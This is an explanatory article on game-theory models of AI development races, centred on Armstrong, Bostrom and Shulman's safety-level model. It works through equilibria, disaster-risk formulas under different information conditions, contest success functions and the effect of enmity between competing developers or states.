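# Safety-level race models of AI development: the number of teams, enmity and winner-take-all prizes

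## What a safety-level race model is

A safety-level race model is a game-theory model of developers who compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, usually advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each developer decides how much care to take over safety. Care takes time, so a developer who takes less of it is more likely to finish first but also more likely to cause a disaster, which harms every competitor. Researchers solve these models to find what level of safety the developers choose and which features of the race raise or lower it. The best-known example is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), and many later models keep its basic structure but change one or two assumptions.

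In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several competing firms voiced support. Yet each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. This worry motivates the work described here, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from it.

### The parts of the model

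The players are whoever might build the technology. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams, n. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a military technology, such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies. Mathematically, a player is anything that has a choice to make and prefers some outcomes to others.

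Each team chooses a safety level, s, which is any number from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), so it can reduce its precautions slightly without abandoning them. Each team also has a capability, c, which it does not choose. *Racing to the precipice* treats capability as strength in building AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it more specifically as how fast a firm could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

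Other models represent the same tension with a different choice. In Gan's model, companies choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research, while their safety effort stays constant. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, while a safety threshold, roughly the state of alignment research, advances at its own steady rate. Some models, and the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), offer only two options, safe or unsafe.

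In the original model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A less capable team can therefore beat a more capable one by choosing a lower safety level.

A safety-level race model also includes a rule for when disaster strikes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with s = 0.9 has a one-in-ten chance of causing one. The losers' precautions have no effect, because the losers never finish an AI. Gan's rule is broader because a catastrophe at any company destroys what every company had at stake.

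Payoffs complete the model. A team's own safe success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity: at e = 0 the team is just as happy for the rival to succeed, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, A and B, the expected payoff of A is

s(A) × P(A wins) + (1 − e) × s(B) × P(B wins).

Everything a team has to weigh is in that line. Trimming s(A) raises A's probability of winning and lowers the value of a win.

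### Nash equilibrium and the trimming of safety

The best safety level for one team depends on what the others choose, so the model has to be solved for all teams together. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop. A game can thus have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be anyone's favourite outcome.

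The same idea applies to safety in a hypothetical race between two equally capable teams. Enmity is 1, so each team gets nothing from the other's success. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning if their safety levels are equal, and a team gains ten percentage points for every 0.1 its level is below its rival's. Both start at full safety and take turns choosing the best reply to the other's current level.

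| Move | Safety of A | Safety of B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| A trims | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 19% |
| B replies | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 33% |
| A replies | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 41% |
| Resting point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Team A's first cut in safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. Three quarters of those wins are safe, so A's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Team B's payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.25 even though B has changed nothing, and B now does better by cutting its own safety below A's. Neither team has to wait for the other to move first. B can foresee that A would gain by cutting safety and that B would be left with 0.25 if it stayed fully careful, so B has reason to cut first.

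The cuts get smaller and stop at 0.5. If one team then went down to 0.4, it would win 60 percent of the time with a 0.4 chance of safety, for a payoff of 0.24. If it went up to 0.6, it would also get 0.24. Staying at 0.5 pays 0.25, so neither team moves. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium in this gradual way, with each reducing its safety "a little bit" and then a little more. In their formal model, though, teams choose only once. Their phrase "race to the bottom" can mislead, because the bottom in this example is half of full safety, and in general it depends on the numbers that go into the model.

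Each team has a 50 percent chance of winning in both the first and last rows of the table, but in the last row the chance that anyone gets a safe AI is half as large, and so is each team's payoff. A team that trims safety counts the gain in its own chance of winning and ignores the equal loss in its rival's. With enmity at 1, that lost chance is all the rival loses, since the other team's safe success and the other team's disaster are both worth nothing to it. At lower enmity, the added danger also hurts the rival, because it would have drawn some benefit from the other team's safe success. Both teams would gladly agree to stay at a safety level of 1, but without a way to enforce the agreement, each would be tempted to break it, since the best reply to a fully safe rival is a safety level of 0.75.

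Danger to rivals matters more in Gan's model, where a catastrophe destroys every company's stake. Each company bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the rest falls on others. Gan calls this the "hazard externality". Gan compares racing with a common rule that binds every company to the same research share. In an illustrative calibration, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field if they race, and 69 months under the common rule. The 18 months is an assumption borrowed from a published scenario, so the comparison is more informative than either figure alone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, identify a starker possibility, in which firms race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though reaching it has negative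 expected value for them.

A bad equilibrium is not inevitable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race or pause, and the result depends partly on how bad they think a loss of control would be. For some values, racing is the only stable outcome, even if both states recognise that a mutual race will probably end in ruin. For others, both would rather pause together than race together, but each needs to trust the other to pause. At still other values, both pause.

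### Contest success functions, and two meanings of "winner takes all"

The rule that the highest score always wins ignores luck. Luck is common in real research, and a team that is slightly behind sometimes finishes first. Economists model it with a contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' strengths into each one's probability of winning. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, lists its uses in work on advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, wars, sport and patent races. The formula only has to make the probabilities add up to one and make each competitor's chance rise with its own effort and fall with everyone else's. The rule of ten points for every tenth in the example above is a crude contest success function.

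Two families are common. In one, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the competitors' efforts, and in the other on the difference between them. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that the choice has consequences. With the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits, so two sides can never rest at zero effort. With the difference form, a side that commits nothing keeps some chance, and mutual peace can be an equilibrium. Differences also suit safety-level races for a plainer reason: a score of capability minus safety can be negative, and a ratio of negative scores makes no sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the difference form:

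P(A wins) = exp(m × score of A) / [exp(m × score of A) + exp(m × score of B)].

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the probability of winning. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1 and 73 percent of the time if m is 10, and is almost certain to win if m is 100. At m = 0 every team has the same chance of winning, and as m grows without limit the formula turns into the original rule that the highest score wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low where researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

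Decisiveness is how much a lead affects who wins, not how much the winner gets. People who speak of a "winner-take-all race" often confuse the two. A national lottery with a single jackpot gives one person an enormous prize, yet buying a few more tickets than the next player barely changes the odds. In a school sprint, a lead of half a metre is enough to win, though the prize is only a ribbon. Changing one feature need not change the other. For example, an agreement to share profits would shrink the winner's advantage while leaving a small lead just as likely to win.

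The better models therefore separate the size of the prize from decisiveness, which is how sharply effort or a lead turns into success. Hirshleifer's model has a prize of value V and a "mass effect parameter" that sets how sharply effort turns into success. Roussel and colleagues use a winner's advantage that runs from 0 to 1 and a technological uncertainty that weakens the link between a lead and victory. Gan uses a prize share and a contest sensitivity. The original model assumes infinite decisiveness, and enmity takes the place of the prize, since it sets how much worse it is for a team to see a rival succeed than to succeed itself.

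### From patent races to *Racing to the precipice*

Economists were studying races of this general kind more than thirty years before anyone included an AI disaster in one. Their standard example was patents, because the first firm to make a patentable discovery takes the reward. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), n identical firms each make a single investment in research. Each firm's completion date is random, but a larger investment makes an early date more likely, and the first firm to finish wins a prize. A firm's chance of finishing first equals its own rate of discovery divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, which is a ratio-type contest success function.

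Loury found that each firm invests more than would be best for society because, much as in the two-team example, no firm counts the damage that its own effort does to its rivals' chances. He also found that each firm invests less as the number of firms rises, although the discovery still arrives sooner. Loury's firms pay everything at the outset. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) has them also pay a running cost until one of them succeeds. With that one change, each firm invests more as the number of rivals rises, which was an early sign of how much these results can depend on a modelling detail.

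Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition may produce excessively fast research, which sounds close to the modern worry, but also too little risk-taking. By risk they meant the uncertainty of the research itself, not a catastrophe that everyone would share. Fudenberg and Koh use this difference to distinguish their own model from the older literature. Haste in a patent race wastes resources and deprives rivals of the prize, while in a safety-level race it can also cause a catastrophe that harms the winner.

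The patent models of that period also had each firm choose its investment once. The economist Jennifer Reinganum criticised this because real firms can adjust as events unfold. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that if past research gives a firm no advantage, no firm can pull ahead, and the contest is hardly a race. *Racing to the precipice* kept the single choice but gave teams unequal capabilities from the start.

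The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, issued *Racing to the precipice* as an eight-page technical report in October 2013. Its seven references concern machine intelligence and the hazards of information, and none is a paper on patent races. The model resembles the economic work on patent races from 1979 and 1980, but only later authors, including Gan, compared the two literatures. The journal *AI and Society* published the article version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) in volume 31, pages 201 to 206. The article's abstract ends with a sentence, absent from the 2013 abstract, that makes the practical lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis".

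Whether they do persist has to be worked out separately for each feature of the race. For enmity, the questions are how much safety teams give up as they mind a rival's success more, and whether the answer depends on how much harm a disaster would do. The effect of the number of teams is harder to predict by intuition, since an extra competitor adds pressure but also reduces everyone's chance of winning, and Loury's dispute with Lee and Wilde shows how easily such an effect can change sign. For prizes, the problem is to separate the effect of a larger reward from the effect of small leads deciding more. Races also differ in what teams know. Teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own; each may know only its own; or all may know everyone's. A team that learns the truth might find that it has a comfortable lead or that a rival is close behind, and it is far from obvious which discovery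 would matter more for the risk of disaster.

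## The original model, solved step by step

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman solve their model three times, changing only what the teams know about capabilities. Teams have no information about capabilities in the first version, each team knows only its own capability in the second (private information), and all teams know everyone's in the third (public information).

### The assumptions

As before, the team with the highest score c − s wins, and only the winner's safety level matters. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Each team's capability c is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. All n teams have the same enmity e towards one another, and each chooses its safety level s to maximise its expected payoff, without seeing the others' choices.

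The rule that only the winner's safety matters is less restrictive than it looks because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a careless team that finishes a disastrous AI first has by definition won the race. They leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that the payoffs also fit accidents less severe than the end of humanity, provided they hurt all firms equally, for example by leading to a complete ban on the technology.

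Each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team with no precautions therefore ties with the strongest possible team at full safety. At μ = 10, full safety lowers a team's score by only a tenth of the range of capability. μ matters because it reflects how far apart the teams are likely to be. If every team became more capable by the same amount, nothing in the model would change, because only differences between scores decide the race.

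The first two solutions both use the value of taking a win from a rival. Suppose that two teams have the same safety level s. A team's average payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if its rival wins, so taking the win is worth es. But cutting safety also makes the wins the team would have had anyway more dangerous. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss from a small cut are equal.

### When teams know no capabilities

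Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to not knowing their own teams' capability, because they knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All teams are then in the same situation, so the natural solution is for them all to choose the same level s, which gives each a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its level by a small amount ε, its score rises by ε, as if its capability were drawn from between ε and μ + ε instead of between 0 and μ. The team gains a slice at the top of the range, where it always wins, and loses one at the bottom, where it hardly ever won. Since the top slice has probability ε/μ, the cut adds ε/μ to the team's chance of winning, however many rivals it has.

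Each extra win is worth es, so the cut brings in es × ε/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now less safe by ε, so the cut costs ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ ≥ en.

With two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. The two-team table in the previous section reached the same level because it assumed that giving up a tenth of safety raises a team's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which equals the rate 1/μ when μ = 1.

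This derivation looks only at very small cuts. It shows that a tiny change does not pay, but a team might still gain from a large one, and Armstrong and colleagues do not check. The following calculation is not in their paper. The slice argument also works for a cut of any size d up to μ, as long as it counts the few wins lost at the bottom of the range. The team's chance of winning becomes

1/n + d/μ − (d/μ)^n / n.

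The part of the team's payoff that depends on its own choice is this chance multiplied by (es − d), where es equals μ/n at equilibrium. Without the small last term in the chance, the product is μ × [1/n² − (d/μ)²], which is largest when d is zero. While d is below μ/n, the last term only makes a cut less attractive. Above μ/n, the team's own AI would be so unsafe that the team would rather lose than win. Large cuts therefore don't raise the team's payoff either.

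Raising safety by d does not help a team either, because it reduces the team's chance of winning to (1 − d/μ)^n / n, and this loss always outweighs the extra safety. The solution is therefore an equilibrium.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team can now adapt its safety to its own capability, so the solution is a rule s(x) that gives a safety level for each possible capability x. In this solution, called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each team follows the best rule given its own information and the other teams' rules.

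Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team ends up with a higher score. Otherwise a team could improve its chances by destroying some of its own capability, which makes no sense. The most capable team therefore always wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals are weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues later proved that the more capable team also ends up with a higher score in a two-team version of the race that includes luck.

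How many rivals does a small cut overtake? That depends on how closely the scores are packed. If stronger teams also choose more safety, their scores are closer together than their capabilities. Suppose that every team sets its safety at half its capability, so that its score is the other half. A cut of 0.05 then carries a team past any rival with up to 0.1 more capability. In general, if safety rises by s′ for each unit of capability, a cut of ε overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. The probability that the strongest rival lies within that distance is

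(n − 1) × x^(n−2) / μ^(n−1) × ε/(1 − s′).

Each such win is again worth es. The cost is ε times the chance that the team was going to win anyway, (x/μ)^(n−1). When gain and cost are equal, most of the terms cancel and leave

e(n − 1) × s = x × (1 − s′).

A rule in which safety is a fixed share k of capability satisfies this equation if e(n − 1)k = 1 − k. Solving for k gives the equilibrium rule:

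s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or s(x) = 1 if x ≥ en − e + 1.

Stronger teams choose more safety because they already win more often. If a team that would win 90 percent of the time cuts its safety, it makes those wins riskier and can gain few more. A weak team has few wins to put at risk and many to gain. With two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 1, the rule is s = x/2, so a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4. It wins with probability 0.8, for a payoff of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If it chose 0.3, it would be certain to win, but its payoff would be only 0.30. If it chose 0.5, it would win with probability 0.6, and its payoff would also be 0.30.

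At enmity 1, the race has the same structure as a first-price sealed-bid auction, although Armstrong and colleagues do not draw the comparison. In such an auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less of the item's value as profit. In the race, capability corresponds to the item's value, the score to the bid, and safety to the profit. In the textbook solution for n bidders with uniformly distributed values, each bidder keeps 1/n of the value as profit. The race formula gives the same result, x/n, when e is 1.

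### When every team knows all capabilities

Each team can see exactly how far ahead or behind it is, so averages over possible rivals no longer matter. Let Δ be the leader's capability minus the second team's. To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Suppose the leader has capability 0.8, the second team has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5.

| Leader's safety | Second team's payoff if it stays behind | Second team's payoff if it just overtakes |
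|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

At 0.70 the leader is too careful to be secure, since the second team does better by overtaking it. At 0.60 overtaking no longer pays. In general, if the leader's safety is s, the second team gets (1 − e)s by staying behind and at most s − Δ by overtaking. These are equal when es = Δ, so the highest level at which the leader is secure is

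s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ ≥ e.

The leader would prefer to be even safer, but the second team is too close behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the second team's safety level, which is (1 − e)Δ/e when the lead is smaller than e. In the example, this level is 0.30, so both teams have a score of 0.20, and the tie has to go to the more capable team. The leader would lose if it raised its safety at all.

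This is not the only equilibrium, because the loser never finishes an AI and its safety level therefore has no direct effect on its payoff. If the second team chooses 0.10 instead of 0.30, its score becomes 0.40, and the leader must lower its safety level to 0.40 to match it. Neither team can then do better by changing its own choice alone. If the second team returned to 0.30, the leader would still win at 0.40 and neither payoff would change. If the second team went below 0.10, it would win with an AI that was almost sure to fail. If the leader became more careful, it would lose to a team with a safety level of 0.10. The disaster risk in this equilibrium is 60 percent, compared with 40 percent in the published solution.

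The same calculation, which is again not in the paper, works for any safety level that the second team chooses between 0 and the published one. The leader's safety can therefore be anywhere from Δ to Δ/e, capped at 1, and the published formula gives the safest of these equilibria. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the average disaster risk is 42 percent in the published solution and 67 percent if the second team always chooses zero safety. At enmity 1, the range shrinks to the single value Δ.

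A result from Emery-Xu and colleagues is a good reason to prefer the published solution. They show that the equilibrium is unique if luck plays any part in who wins, and that as the role of luck shrinks to zero, the safety levels approach Δ/e for the leader and (1 − e)Δ/e for the second team. With some luck involved, a second team at 0.10 would sometimes win. It would rather lose, because its own AI would be safe only 10 percent of the time and the leader's success would be worth more to it. It would therefore raise its safety above 0.10, which would make those unwanted wins both rarer and less dangerous. The bad equilibria exist only when the second team is certain that it will lose.

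### From safety levels to disaster risk

In all three conditions the most capable team wins, so the disaster risk is 1 minus that team's safety level, averaged over every possible set of capabilities. An outsider who knew n, e and μ, but not the teams' capabilities, would assign this risk to the race before it started.

With no information, every team chooses the same safety level, so there is no need to average. The risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en.

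With private information, the winner's safety depends on its capability, which is the best of n draws between 0 and μ and averages nμ/(n + 1). If no team reaches full safety, the winner's average safety is this figure divided by en − e + 1. If μ is larger than en − e + 1, teams with capability above that threshold reach full safety, so a race is dangerous only when all n teams fall below it. This has probability ((en − e + 1)/μ)^n. In those races the winner's average safety is n/(n + 1), which leaves a risk of 1/(n + 1).

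With public information, a leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The capabilities of n teams divide the range from 0 to μ into n + 1 stretches, one of which is the gap between the top two teams. Each stretch has the same average length, μ/(n + 1), so the leader's average safety is μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is below e. For larger μ, some leads exceed e and Δ/e rises above 1, so the formula for the average needs an extra term to subtract the excess.

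| Teams know | Disaster risk for smaller μ | Disaster risk for larger μ |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n] |
| All capabilities | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], if μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)μ^n] |

With two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when they have no information, so the risk is 50 percent. With private information, the stronger team sets its safety level at half its capability. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is 66.7 percent. With public information, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/3, so the risk is again 66.7 percent.

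The auction explains why the last two figures agree. If all bidders know one another's values, the strongest bidder only has to match the second-highest value and keeps the difference as profit. If values are private, each bidder has to guess how far below its own value to bid, but the winner's profit is the same on average. Economists call the general result revenue equivalence. In the race, it means that the winner's average safety is the same in the two conditions, provided that enmity is 1 and μ is small enough that no team reaches full safety.

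### Why a larger μ lowers the risk

When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, the safety level they choose depends on μ, the width of the range of capabilities. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, so if the range is ten times as wide, the same cut raises that chance by a tenth as much. The cut still adds the same danger to a win, so teams choose more safety when μ is larger.

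In the other two conditions, μ does not appear in the formulas for safety. A team that knows its capability is 0.4 chooses the same level whether the range ends at 1 or at 10, and so does a leader that knows its lead is 0.2. Raising μ changes only how often such weak winners and narrow leads occur. It has the same effect as multiplying every team's capability by the same number greater than 1. The order of the teams stays the same, but the winner's capability and lead both grow, and its safety level either rises or stays at 1. No race becomes more dangerous, so the average risk cannot rise.

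The table shows the effect for two teams with enmity 1.

| μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

As μ approaches zero, the risk approaches 100 percent in every column, because the teams are then almost identical and the slightest cut in safety is enough to win. With no information, the risk falls to zero once μ reaches en. In the other two columns it approaches zero but never reaches it, because all the teams may turn out to be weak or the top two nearly level.

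Armstrong and colleagues see little that anyone can do about μ because the technology largely determines it. They suggest only directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so making safety easier would also raise μ, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. Halving the score that a team gives up for full safety would have the same effect as doubling μ. In the two-team example with μ = 1 and public information, that would reduce the disaster risk from 67 to 42 percent without changing the teams' hostility or the gap in their capabilities.

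### If every team kept full safety

If all the teams kept s = 1, every team's score would be 1 lower than its capability, so the most capable team would win and there would be no disaster. The most capable team also wins in all three equilibria, so all of the disaster risk comes from safety cuts that don't change who wins.

The table shows one pair of teams in the different cases. Team A has capability 0.8, team B has 0.5, and enmity and μ are both 1.

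| Case | Safety of A | Safety of B | Winner | Disaster risk in this race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | A | 0% |
| No capabilities known | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 50% |
| Own capability known | 0.40 | 0.25 | A | 60% |
| All capabilities known | 0.30 | 0.00 | A | 70% |

Under public information, team B gives up all its safety and still loses. This only forces team A to cut its own safety level to 0.30 to stay ahead.

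Full safety would leave no team worse off, whatever the draw of capabilities, because the same team would win with a safer AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives a formula that measures the loss. Before anyone knows who is strongest, each team has a 1/n chance of winning, and its expected payoff is

average safety × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n].

The part in brackets does not depend on how careful the teams are. A disaster risk of 50 percent therefore halves each team's expected payoff compared with full safety. In the two-team example, the expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.25 with no information and to 0.17 in the other two conditions.

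Even so, full safety is not an equilibrium in that example, because each team would gain by lowering its own safety level, as the previous section showed. When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, they maintain full safety without an agreement only if μ is at least en, which is 2 in this example.

The conclusion that cutting safety is pure waste depends on two assumptions. One is that payoffs depend only on who finishes and how safely, so a team gains nothing if the AI arrives a year earlier. If an early arrival brought benefits such as new medicines, cutting safety would have some value. Gan cites the original model for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, and includes discounting, the lower value of benefits that come later, among the forces at work in a race.

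The other assumption is that luck plays no part. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which each team knows only its own capability, the more capable team still has the higher score, but it also tends to choose more safety. Its lead in score is therefore smaller than its lead in capability, and the weaker team wins more often than it would if both kept full safety. Cutting safety does affect who wins in that version.

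## Enmity between teams

### What the number measures

In the original model, a team cuts safety because it would rather win than see a rival win. Enmity, e, measures how strong that preference is. In units other than the 0-to-1 scale that Armstrong and colleagues use for payoffs, it is a ratio:

e = (value of own success − value of rival's success) / (value of own success − value of disaster).

For example, a firm might value its own success at 100, a rival's at 60 and a disaster at 0. Compared with winning, it loses 40 if the rival succeeds and 100 if there is a disaster, so its enmity is 40/100, or 0.4.

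Enmity in this sense need not involve hatred. The numerator of the ratio is only a difference between two values, and many motives can produce it. A firm may dislike the rival's owners, fear that the winner will be able to dictate terms to everyone else, or have no feelings about the rival and expect to earn 40 less by coming second. If the difference is the same in each case, the firm would choose the same safety level.

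Later authors describe the same quantity in more neutral terms. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it "the opportunity cost of losing the race", and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) say in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that it equally measures how desperate states are to win. The "winner's advantage" in the model by Roussel and colleagues explicitly combines hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a win turns into military power.

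The bottom line of the ratio is easier to overlook. If the firm in the example comes to believe that a disaster would be worth −100 instead of 0, its enmity falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although its opinion of the rival is the same as before. Roussel and colleagues give the cost of a disaster a variable of its own, C, and let it exceed the value of winning. They contrast this with the original model, but the difference is only one of scale. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C turns their payoffs into the original ones, with

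e = W / (1 + C),

where W is the winner's advantage. A state that would lose everything by coming second (W = 1), and for which a disaster is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), has an enmity of 0.2.

This conversion makes their results easier to compare with the others. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For equally capable states and a decisiveness of 10, one of the values Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas imply that both states race if e is above 0.39 and both pause if it is below 0.10. Between those thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.

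### How enmity changes the disaster risk

Lower enmity reduces s × e, the value of taking a win from an equally careful rival, but does not change what a team loses by cutting safety. The table applies the risk formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

| Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 61.9% | 56.3% |
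| 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 46.7% | 22.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39.4% | 9.7% |

Lower enmity reduces risk in every column, as Armstrong and colleagues say it must, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same when luck helps decide the winner. The size of the reduction depends on what teams know about capabilities. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes all of the risk when teams know no capabilities, more than a third of it when they know all of them, and only a sixth when each team knows just its own.

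The middle column is unusual. As enmity approaches zero, the risk of disaster in that column approaches 33 percent rather than zero, even though the teams barely care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this result.

This happens because teams' scores are closer together when enmity is low. At enmity 1, scores run from 0 to 0.5, and a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 overtakes rivals who are up to 0.02 more capable. At enmity 0.1, each team's safety is its capability divided by 1.1, so scores run from 0 to 0.09 and the same cut overtakes rivals who are up to 0.11 more capable. Taking a win from a rival is worth much less than at enmity 1, but a small cut in safety takes many more wins.

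Friendly teams could all stay at full safety if their enmity were exactly zero, since none would gain by reducing safety. But at an enmity of 0.1, a team with capability 0.05 would gain slightly by doing so. It would win only one race in twenty against a fully careful rival, so it would have few wins to put at risk. Teams a little more capable would then have a rival closer behind them and a reason to reduce safety too, and the same reasoning applies to progressively more capable teams.

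Because the value of a disaster is part of e, the formulas also show how teams respond when a disaster would do more harm. For example, two teams with μ = 1 might each lose 50 points if the rival succeeds. If a disaster is 100 points worse than winning, enmity is 0.5. If it is 1,000 points worse, enmity is 0.05. When all capabilities are public, the greater harm lowers the risk from 42 to 5 percent, but the expected loss from disaster, which is the risk multiplied by the harm, rises from 42 points to 49. The teams' extra care roughly cancels the extra harm. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk drops only from 56 to 37 percent, and the expected loss rises from 56 points to 365. In this model, convincing developers that a disaster would be terrible makes them more careful but doesn't reduce the expected loss.

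### Enmity above 1, and unequal enmities

Armstrong and colleagues set aside the case where enmity exceeds 1, meaning that a team prefers a disaster to a rival's win, though this is easy to imagine in real rivalries. The equations can still be solved. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1.5, the risk is 67 percent when nobody knows any capabilities, up from 50 percent at enmity 1, and 73 percent when each team knows only its own. When all capabilities are public, the risk is 67 percent at both enmity levels, because the second team's safety level is already zero at enmity 1 and cannot go lower.

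In the other case, one team minds losing more than its rival does. In the public-information version, the leader's safety is limited by the point at which the second team would rather overtake it than stay behind. Of the two enmities, only the second team's affects that point. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.1 has to lower its safety to 0.3 if the second team's enmity is 1, which makes the risk 70 percent. If the enmities are swapped and the lead stays the same, the leader can keep full safety because the second team is content to come second, and the risk is zero.

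### When states can wait until they know more

In the original model, a team that is certain to lose affects the risk only through the pressure it puts on the leader. Stafford and colleagues study a race in which the trailing team can still win or cause the disaster itself. Their model also includes time, which the original does not.

Two states work on a risky technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state below the top level has the same chance of moving up by one. Each state sees both levels and then decides whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A deployment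 can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on.

Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. These numbers give the same ratio as before, so e means the same as in the original model. Both states would be safe if they waited until one of them reached level 3. But if one state waits, the other may reach level 3 first or deploy something sooner.

Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity between the two states either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Most other features of the race can raise or lower the risk, depending on the rest. The game can have several equilibria, and the finding about enmity applies to the least dangerous one at each level of enmity. States that fail to coordinate on that equilibrium could face a higher risk.

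#### Why a capable laggard gambles

Whether a close race is safer than one with a clear leader also depends on enmity. A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why. In this example, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −e. If it deploys what it has, it has a 10 percent chance of winning, which would improve its payoff by e, and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would reduce its payoff by 1 − e.

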